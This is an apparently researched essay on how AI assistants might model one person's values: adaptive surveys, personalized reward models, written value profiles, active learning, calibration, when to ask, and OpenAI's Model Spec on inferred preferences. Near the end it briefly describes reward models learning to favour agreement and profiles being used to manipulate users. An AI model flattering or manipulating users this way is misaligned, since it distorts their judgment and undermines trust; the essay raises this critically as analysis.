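With enough data on other people, a few answers from one person can be very informative. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a system on the World Values Survey answers of 3,956 people in the United States and Britain. The system summarizes a person's answers as 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. It then picks the unasked question expected to be most informative about the answers it has to predict, updates the numbers after each reply, and stops when no remaining question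 is expected to add much.

For people it had not seen before, the system stopped after about eight of the 131 questions, with 94% of the accuracy gain it would have got from a person's full set of answers. One question gave 44% of that gain, and two gave 70%. A conventional adaptive test, which picks its questions one at a time but places everybody on a single scale, never got above about 42%. That fits the limits of the Spearman-Brown formula, since a more precise position on one scale doesn't help with views that the scale leaves out.

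Eight answers can be so informative because opinions in the survey are correlated. The strongest pattern in how the system adjusted its predictions was a spectrum from religious traditionalism, opposition to immigration and distrust of science to the opposite views. One or two questions would roughly place the nurse on that spectrum. If she is a traditional churchgoer who welcomes immigrants, the system will need to ask more questions, and its stopping rule is supposed to detect that need.

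The 94% figure is a share of a modest gain. In a separate test with people's full answers, Xu and colleagues' model of values correctly predicted 78.9% of held-out answers, compared with 72.7% with no information about the person. Eight questions are therefore nearly as good as 131 for this system, but this doesn't mean they come close to knowing the person. On a second survey, about medicine, science, risk and general beliefs about the world, the system again stopped after about eight questions, with 63% of the possible gain.

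Fine-tuning has also produced poor results. Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less person-by-item signal after fine-tuning. A third fine-tuned model, the SocSci210 model, was less accurate than the item mean on new experiments. Differences in training data explain the apparent conflict between these results and Park's.

| Model | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Other people's answers to the same questions, with their interviews and surveys | New people, same questions | Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% |
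| Peng's team | The participants' earlier Twin-2K-500 answers | New questions | Signal recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points |
| Toubia's team | 500 samples from Twin-2K-500 | Twin-2K-500 items | Signal recovered fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points |
| SocSci210 model | Answers from 170 experiments | 40 new experiments | Accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 73.3% for the item mean |

Park's model was trained on the questions in the test, so only the people were new to it. The models in the second and fourth rows were tested on new questions. Training a model to predict one kind of answer from a person's record, for example answers about risky gambles, may not help it predict answers about algorithms that screen job applicants, and may even mislead it. Park and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can reduce a model's performance on tasks outside its training data, and think that a model of human behaviour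 that works on new questions will need much broader data.

This explanation fits the model from Toubia's team less well, because its training and test data came from the same questionnaire. Five hundred samples may have been too few. By comparison, Park's model was trained on data from about 840 people at a time, who had each answered well over a hundred questions.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to imitate noise. In the new studies by Peng's team, it widened the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions matched individuals less well. Adding randomness to a model's answers can make their spread more realistic while making them less accurate for each person. Suppose the best prediction a model can make from some record correlates with people's answers at 0.3. If the model instead draws an answer at random, giving each option exactly the right probability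 for that person, the correlation falls to 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

Even training on the right questions doesn't help if a person's record lacks the information needed to answer them. In the economic games, Park's fine-tuned model had an average error of 0.24, better than the 0.28 from predicting the sample mean for everyone, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer can beat the mean because the error is the average distance from people's choices, which the median minimizes. The interviews and surveys apparently contained so little information about how generous a person would be with real money that the model learned not to use them.

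If an assistant will often face the same decision, its developer could first ask a few hundred users about it and train on their answers. This might work for deciding whether a clinic may share a patient's records with researchers, but it won't work for deciding whether the nurse should lend her brother money again, because nobody else has had to answer that question. For that decision, the assistant has only what she has told it, though it can always ask her.

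## Learning a user's preferences from comparisons of AI answers

An assistant can learn about the retired nurse without interviewing her, by offering two replies when she asks it something and recording which one she picks. Developers train language models on choices like this using a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would prefer them. A personalized reward model scores them by how much one particular person would. When tested on real people's choices, the personalized models of 2026 pick the preferred reply about 60 to 76% of the time, and most of that accuracy comes from predicting what people in general prefer.

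### From choices to weights

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula in 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. But if all users share one set of scores, the model averages out their disagreements. When half of them prefer formal replies and half prefer casual ones, the model scores the two about equally and can't predict either group's choices.

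Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user a personal score, built from features that all users share:

user's score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose the features are directness and warmth. Reply A has 3 points for directness and 1 for warmth, and reply B has 1 and 2. A typical user weights directness at 0.5 and warmth at 1, so both replies score 2.5. The nurse picks A. The basic learning rule then changes each of her weights:

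new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − predicted probability of her choice) × (A's feature − B's feature)

With a step size of 0.5, her weight for directness rises from 0.5 to 1 and her weight for warmth falls from 1 to 0.75. The model now predicts a 78% chance that she will choose A. The weights would have moved less if the model had already given her choice a higher probability.

In practice, a neural network learns the features, which may not correspond to anything with a name. Cai and colleagues found that two features were enough. They also learn the starting weights from past users. Their method adjusts the weights to fit a tenth of a user's choices, tests them on the other nine tenths, and then changes the features and starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. Users whose choices it still predicts badly count for more in these changes. When the nurse arrives, the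 method has to estimate only two numbers for her.

### Accuracy by number of comparisons

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reward model. The model reads a few of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current question, and scores both replies against those criteria. The criteria can change with the subject. When one user wanted music recommendations, P-GenRM gave 10 of 100 points to creativity. When the same user asked whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions, it gave no points to creativity and 15 to philosophical engagement.

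The researchers used data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from anonymous models, and varied the number of past choices they included.

| Past choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least three choices are needed to reveal a consistent pattern, and they use three in their other tests. One of those tests used PRISM, a collection of conversations between real participants and language models, many about values and controversial subjects. P-GenRM was right 65.3% of the time with 720 PRISM users.

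An ordinary reward model, fine-tuned on the same population but given no information about the individual, scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. P-GenRM therefore did worse than the ordinary model when it had only one or two of the user's choices, and more than half of its rise from 59.8% to 72.7% only brought it level with that model. The levelling off after three choices is also uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points and Cai and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they added choices.

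*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also uses shared features and personal weights, but its method records how uncertain each user's estimate is. In one example, the estimate for a participant with three past choices was much less certain than the estimate for one with nineteen. Accounting for uncertainty improved the method's predicted probabilities. On PRISM, they differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary reward model.

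The table compares personalized and ordinary models on real people's choices. The results for Cai's and Lee's methods cover only people who weren't in the training data. In the Reddit data, annotators chose between two summaries of a post.

| Method | Choices | Ordinary model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% |
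| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The three teams used different base models and sets of users, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. All three methods gained least on PRISM, where the conversations have most to do with values. The subject may not explain the smaller gains, since PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, while Cai's new Reddit annotators each made 50 choices. Several older personalized methods did no better than the ordinary model on PRISM, and some did worse.

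Even these gains may overstate how well the methods work. Zhang's team used versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM that other researchers had filtered to keep users whose choices seemed to depend on personal taste. In everyday use, many choices depend on which reply is simply better, so knowing the user would probably help less.

### Why three choices can seem to be enough

A few choices can reveal a lot about a user's preferences when a model has already learned how people tend to differ. Suppose half of all past users pick the shorter reply 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 20% of the time. If the nurse picks the shorter reply three times in a row, the probability that she belongs to the first group is 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. The model had already learned from other users that people differ over length, much as a survey model learns from other people's answers, so her choices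 only had to indicate which group she was in.

Without help from other users, the same question takes far longer to settle. Suppose the nurse picks the shorter reply 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to tell her apart from someone who has no preference. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of seeing a preference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of comparisons required is then about:

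((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5))² = 47

Detecting a preference takes about 10 comparisons if the user chooses one kind of answer 90% of the time, but 194 if they choose it 60% of the time. An assistant can act on a guess about length with less certainty than this. If the nurse's preference is 70%, the majority of three choices matches that preference 78% of the time. But a user with no preference makes three matching choices a quarter of the time, and would appear to have a strong one.

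A model may also rely on something other than the user's choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt. They then swapped the labels, so that every chosen reply appeared as rejected and vice versa. Although the prompt now described a user with the opposite tastes, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

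The models did use the prompt. In one data set, including past choices raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 53%. This suggests that the models had learned cues that didn't carry over. Wang and colleagues suspect cues such as the questions a user had asked. For example, a model might predict that the nurse wants a traditional reply because she asks about church, regardless of which replies she had picked.

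When the researchers instead used each past choice to adjust a small part of the model's weights, in one direction for the chosen reply and the opposite direction for the rejected one, accuracy on the same data set rose to 75%. Swapping the labels then changed 78% of the correct predictions. These experiments used small models and simulated users, and didn't include P-GenRM. The label swap is easy to run, though, and would show how much of P-GenRM's 72.7% depends on what its users chose.

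### Users unlike the training data

A model that relies on data from other people can be wrong about someone who differs from them. The nurse may like short replies about medicine, which she knows well, and long, gentle ones about her family. After three medical questions, the model in the example above assigns a 98% probability to her preferring short replies, so it will predict the wrong preference when she asks about her brother.

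More choices would eventually correct that mistake, but not every mistake. Suppose she wants replies that take her faith seriously, and hardly anybody in the training data did. The model may then have no feature that measures this. If so, even a thousand choices would not teach it what she wants, because her choices can only change the weights on existing features.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a user's preferences can be predicted from those of similar users. When P-GenRM scored replies using only the preferences of the eight most similar users, its accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the ordinary model on both. Similar users' preferences were more useful as a supplement to information about the user. P-GenRM was most accurate, at 75.9% and 68.1%, when it combined scores from 16 separate attempts to describe the user with scores based on eight similar users,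 then averaged them. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%.

The method worked reasonably well for people with rare tastes as a group. Zhang and colleagues sorted the PRISM users' preferences into 50 clusters of very different sizes, and accuracy averaged across clusters was almost the same as accuracy overall. But the method assigns everybody to the nearest cluster, even people who don't fit any of them, so this result is little evidence of how well it would work for the nurse if she doesn't fit one.

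Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users was only 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this could be due to chance. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. To find out who is really hard to predict, researchers would have to identify the worst-predicted users on one set of choices and then measure the model's accuracy for those users on another.

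### Real users and simulated ones

Many researchers test personalized reward models on simulated users because data on real people's choices is scarce. PersonalLLM, a widely used data set, simulates each user as a mixture of existing reward models. The reply with the higher combined score counts as the one the user prefers.

The method from Lee and colleagues was 95.1% accurate on new PersonalLLM users and 61.6% accurate on new PRISM users. PersonalLLM users are simulated with a formula that applies a weighted mixture of scores consistently, which is exactly the kind of preference the method is built to find. PRISM users are real people, who make mistakes, change their criteria with the subject and care about things the features leave out.

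Personalization also contributed less to the 95.1% than it might seem, because an ordinary reward model scored 90.5% on the same users. Wang and colleagues also tested on PersonalLLM, but there an ordinary model of similar size scored only 48.8%, and their own method scored 61.3%. The two teams presumably selected pairs differently, with Lee's team including many on which most simulated users agree. Accuracy on simulated users therefore depends heavily on how researchers build the test. Researchers can still use such tests to check whether a method recovers preferences known in advance, which they can't do with a real person.

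In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took real people's questions and lists of what each person wanted from an answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, write one answer that met those needs and one that avoided them. Without any information about the person, the best reward model picked the suitable answer 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. One reason may be that human raters also gave the suitable answers higher marks for general quality, about 4.9 out of 5 against 4.3 to 4.7 for the others. The best reward model was also Gemini 3 Flash, which may have recognised its own work.

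Giving reward models the person's earlier questions made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted, the reward models regained their accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. A note that the nurse wants side effects explained and the basics skipped may be more useful to a reward model than a log of everything she has asked.

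There is little evidence that predicting a user's choices more accurately leads to better replies, though we would expect it to. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the replies they helped a small language model produce. The two rankings correlated at 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 replies and at 0.37 when it guided training. With only six models, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found that training a small model with P-GenRM raised the score of its replies from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale of personal fit, but other language models gave the scores.

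### Written profiles of a person's values

P-GenRM writes a description of the user before it produces a score. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a description can capture about a person. One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as judgments about whether a comment was toxic, and wrote a value profile, a short account of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of the second model that received the example ratings, the person's demographics, or no information about the person.

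They measured the information in each by how much it improved the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating, on a logarithmic scale:

information = average log probability with the data − average log probability without it

Suppose a model with no personal data gives the actual rating a probability of 50% every time. Example ratings raise this to 64%, and a profile raises it to 60%. The profile then keeps log(60/50) ÷ log(64/50), or 74%, of the information in the examples.

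Profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the examples on all four large data sets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. This doesn't mean that they explained 70% of how people differ, since the figure covers only what the examples contained. The results also depended on how capable the model that wrote the profiles was. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro helped on all four data sets, but those written by two smaller models gave no significant improvement on toxicity.

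Profiles were more informative than demographics on four of the five data sets that included demographics. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation is very informative. Combining a profile with demographics generally gave the best predictions. PRISM was among the five, but Sorensen and colleagues had only about 8,000 ratings from it and treat that result as noisy.

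The researchers also tested profiles shared by groups of raters, and the results help explain when a few choices are enough. On toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into two groups kept more than half of the information in their example ratings, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. A handful of ratings can place someone in one of eight groups. On hate speech and moral judgments, shared profiles kept much less of the information. The moral judgments dataset covers more than 4,000 distinct values, and people may differ on them in too many ways for a few shared profiles to capture.

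The nurse could read a profile and correct it, which she can't do with a list of weights. Profiles can contain errors. In the example about moral responsibility, P-GenRM wrote that the user gives "values" much more importance on ethical topics, but then assigned values and tone 5 points out of 100.

A user could also write the description herself. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's o3 model predicted a user's choices. It was 62.4% accurate with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the user's own written instructions for how an AI should behave. Accuracy reached 66.2% when the model had the persona, the instructions and the user's ratings of what matters in a reply. The differences are small, but a sentence or two from the user helped about as much as a description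 inferred from choices.

### How often people would repeat a choice

Surveys can be judged against people's repeat answers, but the accuracy figures for Chatbot Arena and PRISM have no retest to compare with. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that a person's answer is the single correct one only to the extent that people are self-consistent.

Suppose the nurse has a real preference between every two replies but picks the wrong one 15% of the time, through haste or a misreading. By the same arithmetic as for her answers about the speech, she would agree with herself 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and a model that knew all her real preferences would match 85% of her recorded choices. More generally, if the error rate is the same for every pair:

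highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

If her errors cluster on close calls, the limit is lower. She might be perfectly consistent on 49% of pairs and choose at random on the other 51%. She would still agree with herself 74.5% of the time, but no model could match more than 74.5% of her choices. A self-agreement rate of 74.5% therefore means the highest possible accuracy is between 74.5% and 85%.

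How good P-GenRM looks depends heavily on where the limit falls in this range. On Chatbot Arena, using three of a user's past choices raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 72.7%. That closes less than a third of the gap between the ordinary model and the limit if the limit is 85%, but three quarters of it if the limit is 74.5%, leaving only 1.8 points to gain. The limit is probably higher for the version of PRISM that Zhang's team used, because it leaves out pairs that the participant rated within 10% of each other, and people are least consistent on such close calls. An assistant would still encounter these close calls in actual use.

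### Choosing the next question

If the nurse will answer only a few questions, the assistant should choose the ones from which it will learn the most about her weights, an approach called active learning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information a choice gives about her weights is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that she chooses the first reply. The product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 90%. As with the kidney patients, the best questions are therefore close calls, here between replies that differ a lot on the features.

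*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose a reply for one person when they ask a question, without data from other users. For a question such as what to cook for dinner, a language model writes 20 answers, and the system represents the meaning of each with 64 numbers. It starts with all possible weights on those numbers. Each time the user picks between two answers, the system discards every set of weights that would have led to the other choice. It then asks the user to compare the current best answer with the one that could still beat it by the most under the remaining weights.

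The researchers tested the system with 960 people, some playing a described character and some following their own tastes. At the end, each person compared the selected answer with the language model's default answer. The table shows how often people following their own tastes preferred the selected one.

| How the system chose its questions | After 5 comparisons | After 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
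| Active learning | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| At random | 73.3% | 76.7% |

An answer picked at random from the 20 beat the default only 43.8% of the time, so even five randomly chosen questions helped a lot. The extra benefit of active learning is less certain. With 120 people in each group, only the gap after ten comparisons comes close to statistical significance. In a second task with images, active learning led by only three points after 20 comparisons.

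Five comparisons are enough here because the system only has to find one good dinner suggestion among 20. It doesn't have to predict what the person will want tomorrow, and it starts afresh with every question. Pădurean and colleagues also assume every choice is correct, which makes the search much faster but lets a single mistake rule out the person's true weights. With an error rate of 15%, only one person in five would make ten comparisons without a mistake. The system did well anyway, so either people made fewer mistakes than that or their mistakes were mostly between answers they liked about equally, where a mistake matters little.

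Mistakes may do more harm when the question is a moral one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that active learning depends on three assumptions: that preferences are stable and unaffected by the order of the questions, that the model has the right form to represent them, and that answers contain little noise. In simulations that broke these assumptions, active learning sometimes did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse. It was still useful when preferences were only slightly unstable or noisy and the model could approximate them.

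The kidney experiments gave reasons to doubt all three for moral choices, since people wavered on hard cases, some changed their criteria, and some followed rules that a weighted sum can't express. Active learning can make such problems worse, because the system chooses each question based on earlier answers. If the nurse misreads an early question about end-of-life care, the system may spend the rest of its questions refining a view she doesn't hold. If it models her choices as a weighted sum when she follows a strict rule, it will keep asking about cases where its formula scores the options almost equally, and may never ask about the ones that would reveal the rule.

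A developer could guard against this by mixing a few random questions in with the chosen ones and checking whether the model predicts the user's answers to the random ones as accurately as its probabilities imply.

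## What an AI system can decide from a model of one person

An assistant with a model of the retired nurse could use it to choose how to phrase a reply, to advise her about her brother, to sell her car or to fill in her ballot. The model might be good enough for phrasing a reply but far from good enough for filling in the ballot, because mistakes in higher-stakes decisions do more harm and she has less chance to notice and undo them.

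### From tone to votes

The assistant's personalized tone and format only have to suit her better than its defaults do. If the assistant wrongly guesses that she likes short replies, she sees the problem at once and can ask for more detail. A developer can test the personalization by showing users personalized and default replies without labels and counting how often they prefer the personalized ones. In a similar test by Pădurean and colleagues, people preferred the selected answer 79% of the time after five comparisons. Even the few points of accuracy that personalized reward models add would help here.

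Giving advice that fits a person's outlook is harder, because the assistant has to know how that person differs from others, including similar people. Suppose a woman asks whether to let her brother move in. An assistant that assumes she is a typical churchgoer of her age might stress family duty, when she is worried that he will never leave. She may not notice the mistake, because putting family first sounds like sensible advice for anyone.

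High overall accuracy wouldn't show that a model is fit to give such advice, because predicting the average answer to each question scores about as well. How well the model predicts a person's differences from that average would be better evidence, especially for people who disagree with most of their own group. The simulations that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered about a quarter of the stable, individual part of people's policy views. An assistant could use a model like that to help decide which consideration to mention first, but shouldn't use it to decide which ones to leave out.

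An assistant that spends a person's money has to predict what she would do, rather than what she would say, accurately enough for the purchase at hand. Survey accuracy is weak evidence of this, since even simulations that predicted attitudes well could barely tell people apart in games played for real money. A trial of a few months would be stronger evidence. The assistant would record what it would have bought while she does her own shopping, without showing her its choices in case they influence her. The total cost of the mismatches is more informative than their number, because one wrong flight matters more than ten wrong boxes of tea.

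Negotiating for someone is more demanding than shopping for them. To sell a user's car, an AI assistant needs to know the lowest price she would accept. If its guess is too low, she may lose money, and if it is too high, she may lose the sale, and she probably won't find out in either case.

To vote or make a moral decision for someone, an AI assistant would have to match the judgment she would reach after thinking the question through. Showing that it can would require asking her about that decision on several days and letting her see the model's prediction and reject it. By then she would have answered the question herself, so the assistant could follow her answer.

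An accurate model of a person's values doesn't give an assistant the authority to decide for them. A man who knows exactly how his wife will vote still can't cast her vote. But if she is unconscious and a relative has to decide about her treatment, a model of her views could inform that decision, much as an old letter of hers might.

If many people let the same language model vote for them, its errors wouldn't cancel out. A skew as large as the one on deportations in the first Twin-2K-500 test would turn a 60% majority into a 41% minority. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) describes a way of correcting simulated answers that improved them in all its tests, but it still recommends that consequential decisions continue to be based on human data.

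### Ten decisions in a row

The best prompted simulations in Park and colleagues' study got 72.8% of survey answers right. If an assistant made ten decisions with that accuracy, and its errors were independent of one another, the chance that all ten were right would be:

0.728¹⁰ = 0.042, or about 4%

People's own answers two weeks later matched their first ones 79.5% of the time, so the chance of matching on all ten decisions would be 0.795¹⁰, or about 10%, if each is independent. For a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the assistant would need to be right about 99% of the time on each. Not every task requires that. The nurse would probably be satisfied with seven good news stories out of ten, but not if three of ten payments went to the wrong people.

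The errors are unlikely to be independent, because many will come from the same misunderstanding. If an assistant's model wrongly ranks saving money as her top priority, the assistant will make mistakes about hotels, heating and birthday presents. Suppose a model is always right on half of all subjects and right 45.6% of the time on the other half, which averages 72.8%. If ten decisions all concern one subject, picked at random, the chance of getting all ten right is about 50%, compared with 4% if errors were independent. The chance of five or more mistakes also rises, from 11% to 36%.

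Some of the mismatches behind the 10% figure for people are slips, but others may be changes of mind. If the nurse has changed her mind about welfare, her new answer is her view, and there is nothing to correct. She can say why she changed it, and she will live with the result. When a model gets her view wrong, the assistant acts on a view she doesn't hold, so a developer can't excuse the model's errors by pointing out that she is inconsistent too. If she changes her mind after the model is built in March, the assistant will also keep acting on her old view until somebody updates the model.

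### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure can ask. If it acts without asking, its expected loss is the chance of error multiplied by what the error would cost. If it asks, and she answers correctly, the only loss is her time and patience. It should therefore ask when:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of the question

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow, an early pattern recognition researcher, with formalizing the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

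Suppose the nurse would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption. The wrong tea costs her $2, so the assistant should ask only if its chance of error is above 25%. Buying the wrong non-refundable ticket costs her $400, so it should ask if its chance of error is above 1 in 800, which in practice means always. A model that is right 72.8% of the time has a 27.2% chance of error, so it would have to ask even about the tea.

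When one answer settles many decisions, a smaller chance of error justifies asking. If she would drink the wrong tea ten times before complaining, the mistake costs $20, and a 2.5% chance of error is enough. An assistant should therefore ask more in its first weeks than later. Broad questions, such as how much it may spend without checking, prevent more interruptions than narrow ones. But if it asks too many questions, she may start approving things without reading them.

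The person's answer won't always be right, so the benefit of asking her is how much it lowers the chance of error. When she is torn between two options, asking lowers it very little. She may still want to make the choice herself, and then deciding without her is a loss to her even if the assistant picks well. The harm of an error should also include any harm to others, such as a patient waiting for a kidney.

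### Whether models know when they are unsure

The rule works only if an assistant can estimate its own chance of error. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines predicted preferences as calibrated if their probabilities match how often the predictions come true. When a calibrated model gives replies an 80% chance of winning a comparison, users choose them 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, finding the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to half of its predictions but only 80% of them come true, and assigns 60% to the other half and 60% come true, the calibration error is 5 percentage points.

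In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the asking rule. They had 88 paid online survey takers answer 25 demographic questions and about 50 others. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The system filled in an answer when the model gave its prediction a probability above 75%, which happened for about half of the questions, and left the rest to the person. Participants then also answered the questions the system had filled in, so the researchers could check the predictions.

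The answers that the system filled in were off by 0.97 points on average. The average error across all the questions was 1.22 points, which implies about 1.5 points on the questions left to the person. The model's confidence was therefore informative, but much too high. It implied that at least 75% of the filled-in answers would be exactly right. If they had been, the rest would have had to miss by nearly four points on average to produce an error of 0.97, which is hardly plausible on a six-point scale. Some of the confident predictions may also have concerned questions that most people answer alike.

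Personalized reward models are sometimes better calibrated than ordinary ones. The method from Lee and colleagues gave much better probabilities than an ordinary reward model on PRISM, but its results on the Reddit summaries were mixed. With 100 choices per person in the training data, it cut the calibration error from 13.5 points to 7.6, but with 150 it did slightly worse than the ordinary model (12.2 points against 11.6).

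A model can be well calibrated and still predict poorly. One that gave each of two replies a 50% chance every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting which reply the person prefers. On PRISM, Lee's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.224, not far below the 0.25 that such a model would score. An assistant relying on those probabilities would have to ask the person about almost everything, which is tiresome but better than acting with false confidence.

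Simulations' probabilities predicted answers better than the sample's overall split did in Park and colleagues' study, but not in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's. A model that is calibrated on familiar questions may also lose that calibration on other kinds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites research on factual questions in which models' stated confidence was often too high, and confidence became a less reliable guide when the kind of question changed. A model can also be calibrated across all its users but overconfident about one of them. If its confidence doesn't fall for the groups it predicts less accurately, such as people with less education, a single confidence threshold will let through more errors about those groups.

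A model that can recognize an uncertain preference may still fail to ask about it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how people want an assistant to treat a preference that may be out of date. In one example, a user starts out preferring savory dishes, then brings up visits to bakeries nearby, and in the end tells the assistant that sweet things now appeal to her. The researchers showed people conversations like this in five languages and had them choose between replies. People chose the reply that acted on the preference 90% of the time when it was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it had become uncertain. In the uncertain case, 82% of choices went to replies that asked, checked or offered options.

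Eight language models mostly acted on the old preference anyway. In uncertain cases, they picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but wrote a suitable one only 37% of the time. General instructions about when to ask didn't solve the problem, but when the researchers told the models which strategy to use in a particular reply, the models used it 95% of the time. It might therefore help to have a separate step decide whether to ask and then instruct the model. The exact percentages matter less than the gap between recognizing a good reply and writing one, because language models wrote the test conversations and judged the replies, and developers have released stronger models since.

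### Whether AI should follow individual values

Supporters of personalized alignment argue that an assistant built for everyone or for a group serves people with unusual views badly. A model of the nurse alone could give weight to her faith without predicting that she would stop the speech against religion.

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes highly personalized language models that ask their users questions, keep learning from them and try to emulate their values. These models are meant to amplify the person instead of replacing them, and to protect their personal information from increasingly powerful AI. The goal is attractive, but a model that knows little about the nurse would amplify its own guesses about her.

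People who think an AI should follow the norms of its role, such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, object to relying on even a perfect model of a person's values. A good accountant, for example, doesn't hide a loss from a client who would rather not know. One reply is that norms leave many choices open. The accountant has to report the loss but can choose how to explain it, and the right investment afterwards depends partly on how much risk the client wants. Norms could set the limits, and a model of the user's values could guide choices within them. This compromise helps less when people disagree about the norms themselves, such as whether a doctor may help a patient die.

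Others think AI should serve the values a person would hold after reflection. This avoids treating every impulse as a value, but it requires predicting what the person would conclude. Researchers can check a predicted survey answer within two weeks, but they may never be able to check this kind of prediction because the person may never do the reflection.

Critics also fear flattery and manipulation. People may prefer replies that agree with them, in which case a reward model will learn to favour agreement. A seller could also use the nurse's profile to choose its arguments. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found that people increasingly treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public data, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers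 also analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. These donors often hadn't realized they were using AI this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

Personalization could make this harder to notice, because advice that matches the nurse's outlook may feel like her own opinion. It could also mislead developers. If she adopts the assistant's suggestions, her later choices will partly reflect them, and the assistant's model of her will look more accurate without containing any new information about what she valued before.

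Developers can limit what personalization changes. A profile could affect the tone of a reply, its examples and the order of its arguments, but not the facts or the risks it mentions. Developers could test this by asking the same medical question with many profiles and checking that every reply contains the same warnings.

### How OpenAI weighs instructions against inferred values

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives this reason for inferring values: instructions don't cover every situation, so models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in the rest.

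Under OpenAI's Model Spec, inferred preferences may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site. OpenAI's rules rank highest, followed by those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred, and it should treat a one-off request as a lasting preference only if the user says so.

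Suppose the nurse tells an assistant to write to her senator in favour of welfare cuts, and its model of her predicts that she would regret the harm to poor families. Under the Spec, the assistant should write the letter, and it may also raise the point with her. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages under which an assistant may help users reflect, for instance before they send an angry email they might regret, but shouldn't treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision "the user has already made". OpenAI warns that an assistant that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

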